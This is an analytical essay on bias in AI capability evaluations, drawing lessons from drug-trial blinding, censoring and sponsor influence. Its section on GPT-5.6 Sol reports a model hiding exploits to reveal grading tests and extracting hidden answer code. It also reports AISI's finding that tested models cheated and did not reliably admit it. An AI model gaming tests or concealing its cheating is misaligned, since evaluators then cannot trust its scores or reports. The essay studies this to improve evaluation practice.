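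An uplift trial has a comparison group, so a generally strict grader does less harm. The main danger is a grader who treats the two groups differently, which blinding is well suited to prevent. In an invented trial with 60 people in each group, 18 succeed with the model and 6 without it. Luck alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. Now suppose a grader who knows which group each person was in, and hopes the model is safe, marks three of the 18 successes as failures and one failure in the other group as a success. The counts become 15 and 7, a difference that luck would produce about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit for significance. The grader has changed 4 of the 120 verdicts, or 3%, the same share that produced the bias in the typical trial in the 2012 study.

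The direction of bias is harder to predict for graders of AI tests than for doctors, who usually hope that a new drug works. An employee who wants a model released may hope for a low score, while a colleague who is proud of the model may expect a high one. An outside researcher who worries about AI may be readier to see danger in a vague plan. The averages from medicine show that expectations can change a result, but they don't establish the direction or size of the bias for any particular group of graders.

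### Do people rate an AI model by its reputation?

People rate the same AI model differently depending on what they have heard about it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six GPT and Claude models. Participants first saw a page that described their model accurately, presented it as a stronger model or presented it as a weaker one. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. They then used the model for three tasks: creating an image to match a target, writing a job application message and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials.

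Before using a model, people who had read an inflated description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for people who had read an understated one. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed, even though the people who had read the inflated description were using weaker models on average. How much a person's opinion changed depended on whether the model had met their expectations, and was not clearly linked to the quality of their work.

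The description didn't clearly affect the quality of the work. GPT-5 scored the work against a written rubric, and the scores rose with the model's true ability. The scores were fairly rough, since they correlated with human raters' scores at only about 0.30, but the human raters agreed with one another no better.

Morabito and colleagues conclude that any evaluation based on users' opinions should either hide the model's identity or measure what users expected. This supports blinding in principle, but the experiment differs from a dangerous capability test. Its participants gave their overall impression of a tool they had just used. An expert who marks somebody else's plan against a detailed rubric has less room for impressions, and may be much less affected by expectations about the model.

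The experiment also shows that the descriptions changed how people worked, which blinded grading would not prevent. In the task with the initials, people given the inflated description stayed about twice as close to the model's wording as people given the understated one. Participants in an uplift trial who had heard that their model was brilliant might likewise follow its advice with less checking. Even if a blinded grader marked their plans perfectly, the result would reflect the model's reputation as well as its ability.

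### Do AI graders favour their own family?

At least one AI grader has given clearly higher marks to its own family of models. In *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played a chatbot in conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. The same three models then graded all 3,000 resulting messages for psychological safety on a scale from 0 to 5, using identical instructions.

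Google's Gemini gave messages from its own model family an average of 4.14, while the other two graders gave the same messages 3.16. Keeman and Keeman call this a self-preference premium of 0.99. The GPT and Claude graders each scored their own family's messages about 0.12 lower than the other graders did.

However, much of Gemini's premium is general leniency. Gemini gave an average score of 4.56 across all the messages, compared with 4.05 from GPT and 3.67 from Claude. These averages imply that Gemini also scored the other families' messages about 0.56 higher than the other graders did, so only about 0.43 of the premium is specific to its own family. The same calculation makes Claude look less neutral, because it scored other families' messages about 0.89 lower than the other graders did but its own family's only 0.12 lower, a difference of 0.77. That could be favouritism, but Claude's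 messages may have been better, and graders have less room to disagree when most scores are close to the maximum.

The leniency had serious effects, whatever its source. Gemini marked 9.7% of the responses to a person in crisis as failures, while Claude marked 30.8%. Keeman and Keeman argue that averaging several AI graders is therefore unsafe, because the average still reflects some of the lenient grader's tendency to miss failures. They have an interest in that conclusion because they offer their own grading model. They also compared the AI graders with only one human, a psychologist who had helped design the test.

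Favouritism would have the opposite effect in a dangerous capability test, because a high mark for a plan to grow a virus makes a model look dangerous, whereas a high mark for psychological safety makes it look safe. A developer that used its own model as a grader might therefore overstate the danger, if the grader also favoured its family's answers in biology. Removing the model's name from the answers might not prevent this, because the grader could be responding to a familiar writing style. Using a grader from another model family would be a more direct remedy, although that grader might itself be too strict or too lenient. Morabito and colleagues say it remains unclear whether AI graders change their scores when they learn which model wrote an answer.

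No published study seems to have tested directly whether blinding changes the result of a dangerous capability evaluation. Gupta and colleagues blinded their experts, but blinded grades alone can't show how the same experts would have graded if they had known who had used a model. To find out, a developer could give experts the same transcripts with the model's real name, a false name or no name, chosen at random for each expert and transcript. If the scores changed with the name, the size of the change would measure the bias that blinding removes. In a second version, the developer could tell only some experts that a high score would delay a release, to test whether knowing the stakes affects scores more than knowing which model they are grading.

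## What happens when cases drop out of the analysis?

A blinded reviewer can judge only the cases they receive. In cancer trials, patients often leave the central analysis just as their disease is getting worse. AI testers drop runs because the model cheated or refused, the test environment broke, or time ran out. If the missing cases would have turned out differently from the rest, the result will be wrong however carefully the reviewers judge the remaining cases.

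### Why patients disappear just before they progress

In cancer trials, researchers rarely see the disease progress in every patient, because some patients are still stable when the trial ends and others stop coming for scans. Researchers censor these patients, meaning they count each one as progression-free up to the last scan and leave them out of the calculation after that. The standard graph, the Kaplan–Meier curve, shows the estimated share of patients still progression-free at each date. At every scan, statisticians calculate the share of patients still under observation who did not progress, and they multiply these shares together as the trial goes on.

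This calculation assumes that censored patients would have progressed at the same rate as the patients who stayed. That is reasonable for a patient who joined late and was still stable when the trial ended. It is much less reasonable when the local doctor sees progression and the central reader doesn't. The doctor takes the patient off the drug and the scans stop, so the central reader never sees a later scan that might change their mind, and the central analysis censors the patient.

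Suppose 100 patients take a drug and have scans at weeks 12 and 18. At week 12, the central readers see progression in 20 patients. The local doctors see it in the same 20 and in 20 others, and all 40 leave the trial. The central analysis counts the first 20 as progressed and censors the other 20. At week 18, the central readers see progression in 15 of the remaining 60.

The curve shows 60% of patients progression-free at week 18 (80/100 × 45/60). A quarter of the 60 patients who stayed progressed, and applying that rate to the 20 censored patients is equivalent to counting 5 progressions among them. If the central readers would have seen progression in all 20 by week 18, had those patients been scanned, then 55 patients would have progressed and the true figure would be 45%.

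The central reader's progression date is lost only when the local doctor sees progression first. Slides by Dodd illustrate this with two patients. For the first, the central reader sees progression at week 12 and the local doctor at week 18, so the central analysis has a date. For the second, the local doctor sees progression at week 12, and the central date is lost because the central reader would not have seen it until week 18.

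### How far does central review exaggerate?

*Exaggeration of PFS by blinded, independent, central review (BICR)* (Stone, Gebski and colleagues, 2018) uses simulated trials to estimate how large this error can be. In one scenario, the true median progression-free survival by central review was 19 months, and patients were scanned every 12 weeks. The central curve was materially wrong whenever the correlation between local and central progression times was 0.4 or more, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together.

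The error gets worse as the local doctor and the central reader agree more closely, because a censored patient is then more likely to have been about to progress in the central reader's assessment. If their readings were unrelated, the local doctor's verdict would not help predict when the central reader would see progression, and censoring the patient would do little harm. The error also grows when patients stay well for a long time compared with the gap between scans.

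Stone and colleagues then looked at three trials in ovarian cancer with BRCA mutations. In the treated groups, the central median was between 6 and 11 months longer than the local one. They conclude that the true median probably lies between the two, and that trials should always publish both.

SOLO2, a trial of olaparib in the same kind of cancer, shows how much the choice can matter. The local doctors' median was 19.1 months with olaparib and 5.5 months with placebo. AstraZeneca (2017), which makes olaparib, also announced a central median of 30.2 months, again against 5.5 with placebo. The gain from the drug was therefore 13.6 months on the local reading and 24.7 on the central one. In a letter in The ASCO Post, *Olaparib Maintenance in Ovarian Cancer*, the oncologist Mansoor Raza Mirza objected that the central analysis had left out, without explanation, 26 of the olaparib group's 107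 progressions or deaths. Informative censoring could account for many of those omissions. It could also explain why only the olaparib median moved, because the placebo patients progressed so quickly that the gaps between scans mattered less.

Part of the error arises because the usual curve treats the scan date as the date of progression, when the cancer could have grown at any point since the previous scan. Lavery and Panageas (2019), in *Appropriate statistical methods are available to handle biases encountered in blinded, independent*, point out that the simulated medians were wrong even when the local and central dates were identical, so informative censoring can't explain the whole error.

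Dropped cases affect the hazard ratio much less than the median. If both groups lose similar patients at similar rates, most of the error cancels out, which fits the close agreement between local and central hazard ratios in the Roche trials. The error is less likely to cancel when one group loses more patients than the other, or a different kind of patient.

Blinding doesn't prevent cases from dropping out at different rates in each group. Some patients stop taking a drug because of its side effects, whether or not they know what it is. *Informative censoring in maintenance therapy trials for advanced ovarian cancer*, by Woodford, Lord and colleagues, examined 20 double-blind trials with 8,256 patients. A median of 12% of patients on the new drugs stopped for reasons other than disease progression, compared with 2% on placebo.

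Woodford and colleagues reconstructed the patient data from the published curves and recounted some of the censored patients in the treated groups as progressions. Recounting a random 10% of them reduced the estimated benefit by 6%. Recounting all of them reduced it by 29%, and the number of statistically significant results among the 22 comparisons fell from 19 to 14. The 29% figure is a worst case, since many of these patients were still well when the researchers closed the data.

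### Sotorasib and the patients who left

CodeBreaK 200, a trial of Amgen's drug sotorasib, shows what happens when more patients leave one group than the other. Sotorasib targets a mutation found in some lung cancers. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2021, based on tumour shrinkage in a trial without a comparison group, and required Amgen to confirm that it helped patients. Amgen randomly assigned 345 patients to sotorasib, a pill, or docetaxel, an older chemotherapy given into a vein. Patients and their doctors knew which drug they were getting, but central readers judged whether the cancer had progressed.

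Patients on sotorasib had longer progression-free survival, with a median of 5.6 months against 4.5 in the comparison group (hazard ratio 0.66, 95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.86). Overall survival was about the same in both groups (hazard ratio 1.01). In October 2023, the FDA asked its cancer advisory committee whether the progression-free survival result was reliable.

In a briefing document, the FDA (2023) raised doubts about a trial in which 23 of the 174 patients assigned to docetaxel never took it, compared with only 2 of the 171 assigned to sotorasib. The 23 came from 18 trial sites, so a problem at one site can't explain the difference. Sotorasib had been in the news since 2019, and the FDA suspected that patients who had hoped for the new drug left when they didn't get it. Twenty docetaxel patients had no scan after their first, so the analysis censored them on day 1.

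Nobody knows which way these dropouts shifted the result. The patients who left were more likely to have cancer in the liver, which was associated with a worse outcome among docetaxel patients. But they were also less likely to smoke and more likely to have a tumour type associated with a better outcome.

Another 19 docetaxel patients dropped out of the central analysis later. Amgen had changed the protocol so that docetaxel patients could switch to sotorasib after progression, and 46 did. A patient could switch once the local doctor found progression and a separate radiologist confirmed it. The central readers, who supplied the trial's main result, did not have to agree. The 19 switched before the central readers had seen progression, and the analysis censored them at their last central reading.

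The FDA suspected that these 19 were healthier than the other docetaxel patients. They lived for a median of 18.9 months after the local doctor saw progression, compared with 11.8 months for the 27 who switched after the central readers had also seen it. Both groups took sotorasib after switching, so the drug doesn't explain the gap. If the 19 would have stayed progression-free for longer than average, censoring them made docetaxel look worse than it was.

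Censoring these patients may instead have made docetaxel look better, as in the example of the 100 patients. A local doctor and a second radiologist had both seen progression in them, so the central readers might have seen it at the next scan. The missing scans would have settled the question, but the central readers couldn't replace them.

Since it couldn't recover the data, the FDA calculated how unusual the 39 missing patients would have to be to change the conclusion. If their risk of progression was at least 50% lower than that of the docetaxel patients who stayed, the result would no longer be statistically significant. That is conceivable for the 19 who switched, because their death rate after progression was 58% lower than that of the other 27. But this comparison involves small groups and measures death rather than progression, and there is no similar evidence for the 20 who left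 at the start. Losing significance also doesn't mean the drug has no effect. Central readers found that tumours shrank by the required amount in 28% of sotorasib patients and 13% of docetaxel patients, a gap the early dropouts can't explain.

The size of the benefit was uncertain even apart from the problem of missing patients. The medians differed by about five weeks, but patients were scanned only every six weeks. When the FDA allowed for progression at any time between scans, the medians were 4.47 and 4.30 months, a difference of about five days, although the hazard ratio was still 0.71.

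Central review also caused problems. *Sotorasib for KRAS G12C Mutated Locally Advanced or Metastatic Nonsquamous Non-Small Cell* (Puthiamadathil, Song and Vellanki, 2023), the FDA's slides for the meeting, describes an early analysis with a hazard ratio of 0.80, which was not significant. Amgen noticed that the central readers had missed many progressions that the separate radiologist had confirmed, and told the company that ran both sets of readings. That company reread the scans of 13 patients, all on docetaxel, and found about a dozen new progressions, which lowered the hazard ratio to 0.70 and made it significant.

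The charter for the readings ruled out any input from Amgen. The FDA first called Amgen's involvement a violation, then changed the wording to "potential violation" in a list of corrections (FDA, 2023). Amgen (2023) maintains that it found the discrepancy while forecasting when the trial would have enough events, and that the rereading followed the charter. Even if every correction was right, rereading only docetaxel scans could not reveal similar mistakes in the sotorasib group. The FDA advised Amgen not to apply for approval based on the new figure and recommended rereading every scan. The final result of 0.66 came after that full rereading.

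The committee voted 10 to 2 that the centrally reviewed result could not be reliably interpreted, according to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023). The majority cited the early dropouts, the switching, local readings that favoured sotorasib and the conduct of the central review. The two dissenters pointed out that the trial had met its main goal under the planned analysis. The FDA did not grant full approval.

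The evidence that local doctors favoured sotorasib was weaker than the rest. When the local and central dates differed, the local date was earlier in 69% of docetaxel cases and 58% of sotorasib cases, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11, 71 or more than 270 hours

AI testers also have to decide what to do with cases they can't interpret. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. Cheating meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

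METR normally counts such runs as failures. It also calculated the time horizon in two other ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

On the simple curve used earlier for GPT-5.4, a horizon of 11.3 hours means the model completes 41% of 16-hour tasks, a horizon of 71 hours means it completes 82%, and a horizon of 270 hours means it completes 94%. METR had the same transcripts in all three cases.

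Discarding the doubtful runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. A strong model completes nearly all the short tasks, so its time horizon depends on a small number of long ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already warned that models were close to exhausting the test and that the test needed longer tasks. With so few long tasks left, the upper limit of the estimate is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

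METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. It based this conclusion on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion may well have been right, but the time-horizon test could not have supported it alone.

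Other testers have the same difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked for cheating in its computer security tests had tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

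### Twenty tasks and three scores

In an invented test, a model attempts 20 long tasks. It solves 4, fails 6 and cheats on the other 10.

| Treatment of the 10 cheated tasks | Score | How many the model would have solved honestly, on this assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 4 ÷ 20 = 20% | None |
| Discard | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% | 4 of 10 |
| Count as successes | 14 ÷ 20 = 70% | All 10 |

Suppose a model cheats on 10 of 20 tasks and honestly solves 4 of the other 10. If it could have honestly solved a share *q* of the tasks it cheated on, its true score is (4 + 10*q*) ÷ 20. Discarding those tasks gives the true score only if *q* is 0.4, its success rate on the other tasks. Survival curves similarly assume that censored patients have the same risk as those still being followed.

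A model that cheats only when it is stuck will have a *q* close to zero, so counting cheating as failure will be about right. A model that cheats because the shortcut is quicker may have been able to do most of the tasks properly, and its *q* could be close to 1. The tester can work out a tipping point, as the FDA did for sotorasib. If the question is whether the model can complete half of these tasks, the answer changes when *q* reaches 0.6. Transcripts may help estimate *q*, for instance by showing that the model had made good progress before it took the shortcut.

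All three scores depend on the testers having caught every cheat. If one of the four apparent solutions also came from a shortcut, the lowest score falls from 20% to 15%.

In a test of hacking ability, cheating may itself be evidence of danger. A model that breaks out of its assigned target and steals the answer from the scoring system hasn't completed the exercise, but it has broken into a computer. Counting that run as a failure is correct when measuring whether the model can solve the exercise, but it could badly understate the model's ability to attack real systems. The testers could record the task as failed and report the break-in separately.

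### Refusals, crashes and time limits

Dropping refusals from the analysis tends to remove the questions that matter most. Suppose a biology test has 30 general laboratory questions and 10 about a dangerous virus. The model answers 24 of the general questions correctly and refuses all 10 about the virus. Dropping the refusals gives a score of 80%, which describes only general laboratory knowledge. Counting them as failures gives 60%, which mixes that knowledge with the model's tendency to refuse. Neither figure shows what an attacker who got around the refusals would learn. It is better to test a version of the model that refuses less, as developers often do.

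Longer runs are more likely to be lost to a broken environment because there is more time for something to break. If the software has a 2% chance of crashing in each hour, 98% of one-hour runs will finish, but only 72% of 16-hour runs will. Crashes can also distort the score on a single task. Suppose a model succeeds half the time, and its successes take 4 hours while its failures take 16. About 92% of the successes and 72% of the failures will finish without crashing, so a tester who discards the crashed runs will report a success rate of 56% instead of 50%.

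Time limits distort results more if testers discard the runs that reach them. In a hypothetical set of ten runs, four succeed, one fails and five run out of time. The score is 4 out of 10 if the testers count the unfinished runs as failures, and 4 out of 5 if they drop them. The first score is correct for the budget the model had, though some of the five might have succeeded with a larger one. A tester could record those five as unresolved at the limit, as medical researchers do with patients who are still well when a trial ends, and publish a curve showing the share of runs that had succeeded by each point in the budget.

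### Which remedies help, and which of them need blinding?

Blinding helps when somebody has discretion over which cases to drop. It can't recover data that nobody collected.

Testers can limit that discretion by setting rules in advance, as in an imaging charter, for what qualifies as cheating or a broken run and how each will count. But setting a rule in advance doesn't make the resulting figure right. Lesan, Olivier and Prasad (2024), in *Progression-free survival estimates are shaped by specific censoring rules*, describe a lymphoma trial, SYMPATICO, that researchers analysed under two established sets of rules. One set, which the FDA prefers, also censored patients who missed two or more visits or started another treatment before progression. Under that set, median progression-free survival in the treated group was 43 months instead of 32, while the comparison group's was 22 months under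 both.

Lesan and colleagues think side effects probably caused sicker patients in the treated group to miss visits, so censoring them left a healthier group in the analysis. The hazard ratio changed much less, from 0.65 to 0.60. They recommend reporting progression-free survival under several sets of rules.

Blinding is useful because somebody still has to apply the rules to particular runs. A reviewer who decides whether a shortcut counts as cheating shouldn't know which model took it, the model's total score, or whether dropping the run would move the model across a threshold. The reviewer should also see runs of every kind. If the company that reread the CodeBreaK 200 scans had given its readers a random, unlabeled selection from both groups, its corrections would have been easier to trust.

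Unlike doctors, AI testers can also fix the problem and run the case again. In the 20-task example, they could close the loopholes and repeat the 10 tasks on which the model cheated. If the model then solved 3 of them, its score would be 7 out of 20, or 35%, and the testers wouldn't need to guess *q*. The new runs may not be perfectly comparable with the original ones. METR believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, and a stricter prompt might also change other parts of how the model works.

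Reruns can introduce bias if testers choose them by result. A model with a 40% chance of solving each task will appear to solve 64% of the tasks if testers give it a second attempt after every failure. The decision to rerun should therefore depend on whether the run had a fault, not on its score, and a reviewer who doesn't know the score can make that decision more fairly. Blinding adds little during the rerun itself, but it becomes useful again when someone grades the result.

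When reruns are impossible or too expensive, testers can publish the highest and lowest plausible results. Lavery and Panageas suggest this for central review. One calculation assumes that every patient censored after a local verdict progressed on that date, and the other assumes that these patients progressed after everyone else in the trial. They also recommend statistical methods that give extra weight to similar patients who stayed, or that repeatedly fill in the missing outcomes with plausible values. These methods give narrower ranges but work only if the researchers recorded whatever made the missing patients different.

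Publishing both limits doesn't require blinding, and it makes the uncertainty hard to hide. A range of 20% to 70% may be too wide to settle whether a model is dangerous, but if the developer's threshold is 50%, it shows that the test can't rule the danger out. Readers who saw only the 20% figure would miss this.

The most direct remedy is to keep collecting data after the local assessment, as the EMA suggests. In their slides on CodeBreaK 200, Puthiamadathil and colleagues recommend central readings in real time and continued follow-up on survival, even for patients who withdraw early. A trial of a rival drug, adagrasib, lets docetaxel patients switch only after the central readers see progression. The drawback for patients is that a doctor who believes a drug has stopped working may have to wait before changing it. Lian and colleagues warn of practical, ethical and legal obstacles to real-time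 review, and Lavery and Panageas think better statistical methods may make the expense unnecessary.

Those ethical obstacles mostly disappear in an AI test, because no patient has to stay on a failing treatment while the testers wait for the answer. When a monitor catches the model opening a hidden answer file, the testers can save the record, block the file and resume the run from just before the model found it. They can also let a run continue past its time limit and record the results both at the limit and at the end. The extra computing costs money.

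## Can reviewers be independent of the company being judged?

In CodeBreaK 200, a trial of an Amgen drug, blinded readers judged the scans, but Amgen still prompted a rereading that made the drug look better. Independence is also hard to arrange in AI testing, because the developer controls the model, the records and the terms of access to them.

### How sponsors tilt drug research

Studies funded by a product's maker tend to favour the product. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways (*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, written for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical research). The company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall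 conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies found that a treatment worked, about 64% of the company-funded ones would.

Poor blinding doesn't explain the gap. Company-funded studies were 1.25 times as likely to have a low risk of bias from blinding, and they did about as well as the others on randomisation and follow-up. But their conclusions matched their results less often (ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.98). Part of the gap may not be due to bias, since a company has good reason to pay for large trials only when a drug did well in small ones. Lundh and colleagues still conclude that industry funding introduces a bias that the usual checks on trial quality don't detect.

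Sponsors can introduce some of this bias when they design a trial. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres and colleagues, 2006) examined company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another, and found that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of them. A sponsor can get this result by giving the rival drug at an unsuitable dose or choosing patients who suit its own drug, even if it carries out every later step honestly.

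Selective reporting can add further bias. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) traced 74 trials that drug companies had registered with the FDA. The FDA judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only 3 were published as negative. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 positive. Even if an outside panel had judged every patient's outcome again, the journals could still have printed the same results.

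AI developers have the same opportunities to influence results, because they choose the tests, how much effort to put into elicitation, and which results to publish. For example, o3's answers on a virology test were probably marked correctly, but OpenAI reported its score on the easier version of the test.

### RECORD: judging the same patients again

In 2007, a pooled analysis of earlier trials linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to heart attacks. Its maker, GlaxoSmithKline, was already running RECORD, a trial comparing rosiglitazone with standard diabetes drugs in 4,447 patients. The trial was open-label, but a blinded committee classified the heart attacks, strokes and deaths. In 2009 RECORD reported no clear harm, with a hazard ratio of 0.93 (0.74 to 1.15) for heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death.

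Thomas Marciniak, a medical officer at the FDA, then went through patients' files. He found people on rosiglitazone who seemed to have had heart problems the trial hadn't counted. Blinding the committee couldn't prevent this kind of error, because the committee depended on people who knew which treatment each patient was getting to send it the right files. In 2010 the FDA restricted the drug and required GlaxoSmithKline to commission an independent review of the trial's outcomes.

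Blinded doctors at the Duke Clinical Research Institute carried out the review, judging the events under the trial's original definitions and again under newer ones. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) reports a hazard ratio of 0.95 (0.78 to 1.17) under the original definitions and 0.97 (0.79 to 1.18) under the newer ones. For heart attacks alone, the ratio went from 1.14 to 1.13.

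The results hardly changed, but the FDA now had more confidence in them, and in November 2013 it lifted most of the restrictions. The review couldn't fix flaws in the trial's design and data. Doctors and patients had known which drug each patient was taking, and the new committee could judge only events that had left some record. There were also so few heart attacks that the new estimate was compatible with an increase of more than 50%.

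GlaxoSmithKline paid for this review but didn't decide whether it would happen. That makes the review a better model for AI than one that developers request when it suits them.

### Which result does an AI developer want?

A drug's maker wants the drug to look effective, but an AI developer may want either a low or a high score on a dangerous capability test. A low score keeps a model below a threshold and spares the company the delay and expense of stronger safeguards. OpenAI had to pause some of its internal work on Astra once it could no longer rule out the Critical level. A high score, such as Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, is a warning, but it is also good advertising because it shows customers and investors that the company is ahead. A model that finds unknown software flaws is also useful to anyone who wants to fix their software.

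These motives don't necessarily cancel out. A developer could use its best tools and a large computing budget on the benchmarks it advertises, then test for danger with a simpler setup. Each score would be accurate for the setup that produced it. Blinded graders who saw only the answers couldn't notice the difference, but an outside reviewer could if the developer let them compare the prompts, tools and budgets.

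A reviewer who refuses the developer's money avoids one conflict of interest but can still have others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier argument that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. A nonprofit whose donors worry about AI could feel the opposite pressure, because an alarming result may help it raise money.

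### Who pays, and who controls what the public reads?

Outside reviewers have worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on very different terms. OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). METR described the terms on which it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out its terms with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Anthropic announced a paid arrangement with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, in September (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026) and "employee-like access" for METR in October (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

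| Arrangement | Who pays the reviewers? | What can they see? | Who controls publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts, 2025 | OpenAI offers payment, and some decline | Early versions of models, sometimes with fewer safeguards or with the model's reasoning | OpenAI approves in writing |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | METR's donors | The model, a version without safeguards, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI's legal and communications staff approve |
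| METR inside Anthropic | METR's donors | Internal tools, offices and staff | METR, with redactions by Anthropic |
| Faculty inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Access comparable to an employee's | Anthropic signs off reports by new firms |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | Transluce's own funds | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | Transluce, with redactions by OpenAI and nothing on internal-only models |

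In every case, the developer agreed to let the outside organisation in. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. None of these arrangements is a blinded review, because the reviewers know whose models they are examining.

METR accepts no payment for its assessments of AI companies. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it turns down donations from employees of leading AI companies. But it does accept large amounts of free model use from the companies, which it needs for testing and also uses in its own research and engineering.

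OpenAI says that testing needs steady funding. It offers to pay every outside assessor, in money or in credit for using its models, and never makes payment depend on the result. That rules out the most direct kind of influence, but an evaluator may still wonder whether an unwelcome report will hurt their chances of another contract.

Anthropic is paying Accenture to assess it, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture has many other clients, so it would survive losing Anthropic's business. But it also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, which gives it a commercial interest in their trusting AI models.

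The right to publish matters at least as much as the money. Under OpenAI's 2025 contract extracts, anything a tester creates or discovers using an unreleased model is OpenAI's confidential information. The tester needs written approval to publish any of it, which could prevent a warning before release, when it would be most useful. In one extract, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then several newer models will have replaced the one tested.

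METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check the report on the GPT-5.6 Sol test only for confidential material. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on. It still supported the exercise as a way to try out methods before a formal system exists.

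The companies continued to negotiate over publication in the autumn. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on two people who knew about the talks. In September, both companies had promised reviewers freedom to publish their main findings. According to the two sources, however, both wanted strict control over what reviewers could publish until at least 5 October, because they feared that reviewers working inside the companies would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own staff watch the reviewers and banning reviewers from working at two companies at once.

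Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, and that it kept the right to approve reports only from new firms still learning how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secrets from reports, not to approve whole reports. The fear of leaks is reasonable, but a ban on working at two companies could make reviewers less independent, because each would depend on a single client.

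### What METR could say about Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic in May 2026 shows that an unpaid outsider with no power over a company can publish an unwelcome assessment. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the evidence didn't support it.

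Much of Anthropic's case rested on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer choices, and pointed to its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated replies to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence, but it agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests.

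A blinded panel could have found the miscounted answer. It would have had more trouble with the rest of METR's criticism, which depended on knowing what Anthropic was trying to show and what other evidence existed. METR also drew on material from a previous review. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists this material, which included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a report, a draft of an internal review, and replies to more than two dozen questions.

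Anthropic planned to revise its report in response, so METR published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended the original. Readers could then see what the company had first claimed. Keeping the first reading of a scan when someone rereads it has a similar benefit in drug trials.

The August risk report was a harder case because Anthropic's public estimate, less than a factor of 2, was so close to its threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There, it put its central estimate just below 2 and considered that more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR, whose own figure was 1.97, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

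METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless concluded that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But readers of the public report alone could not tell how uncertain the company was.

METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from 12 August. The team held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

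The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, say that there were redactions, and list in a table the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

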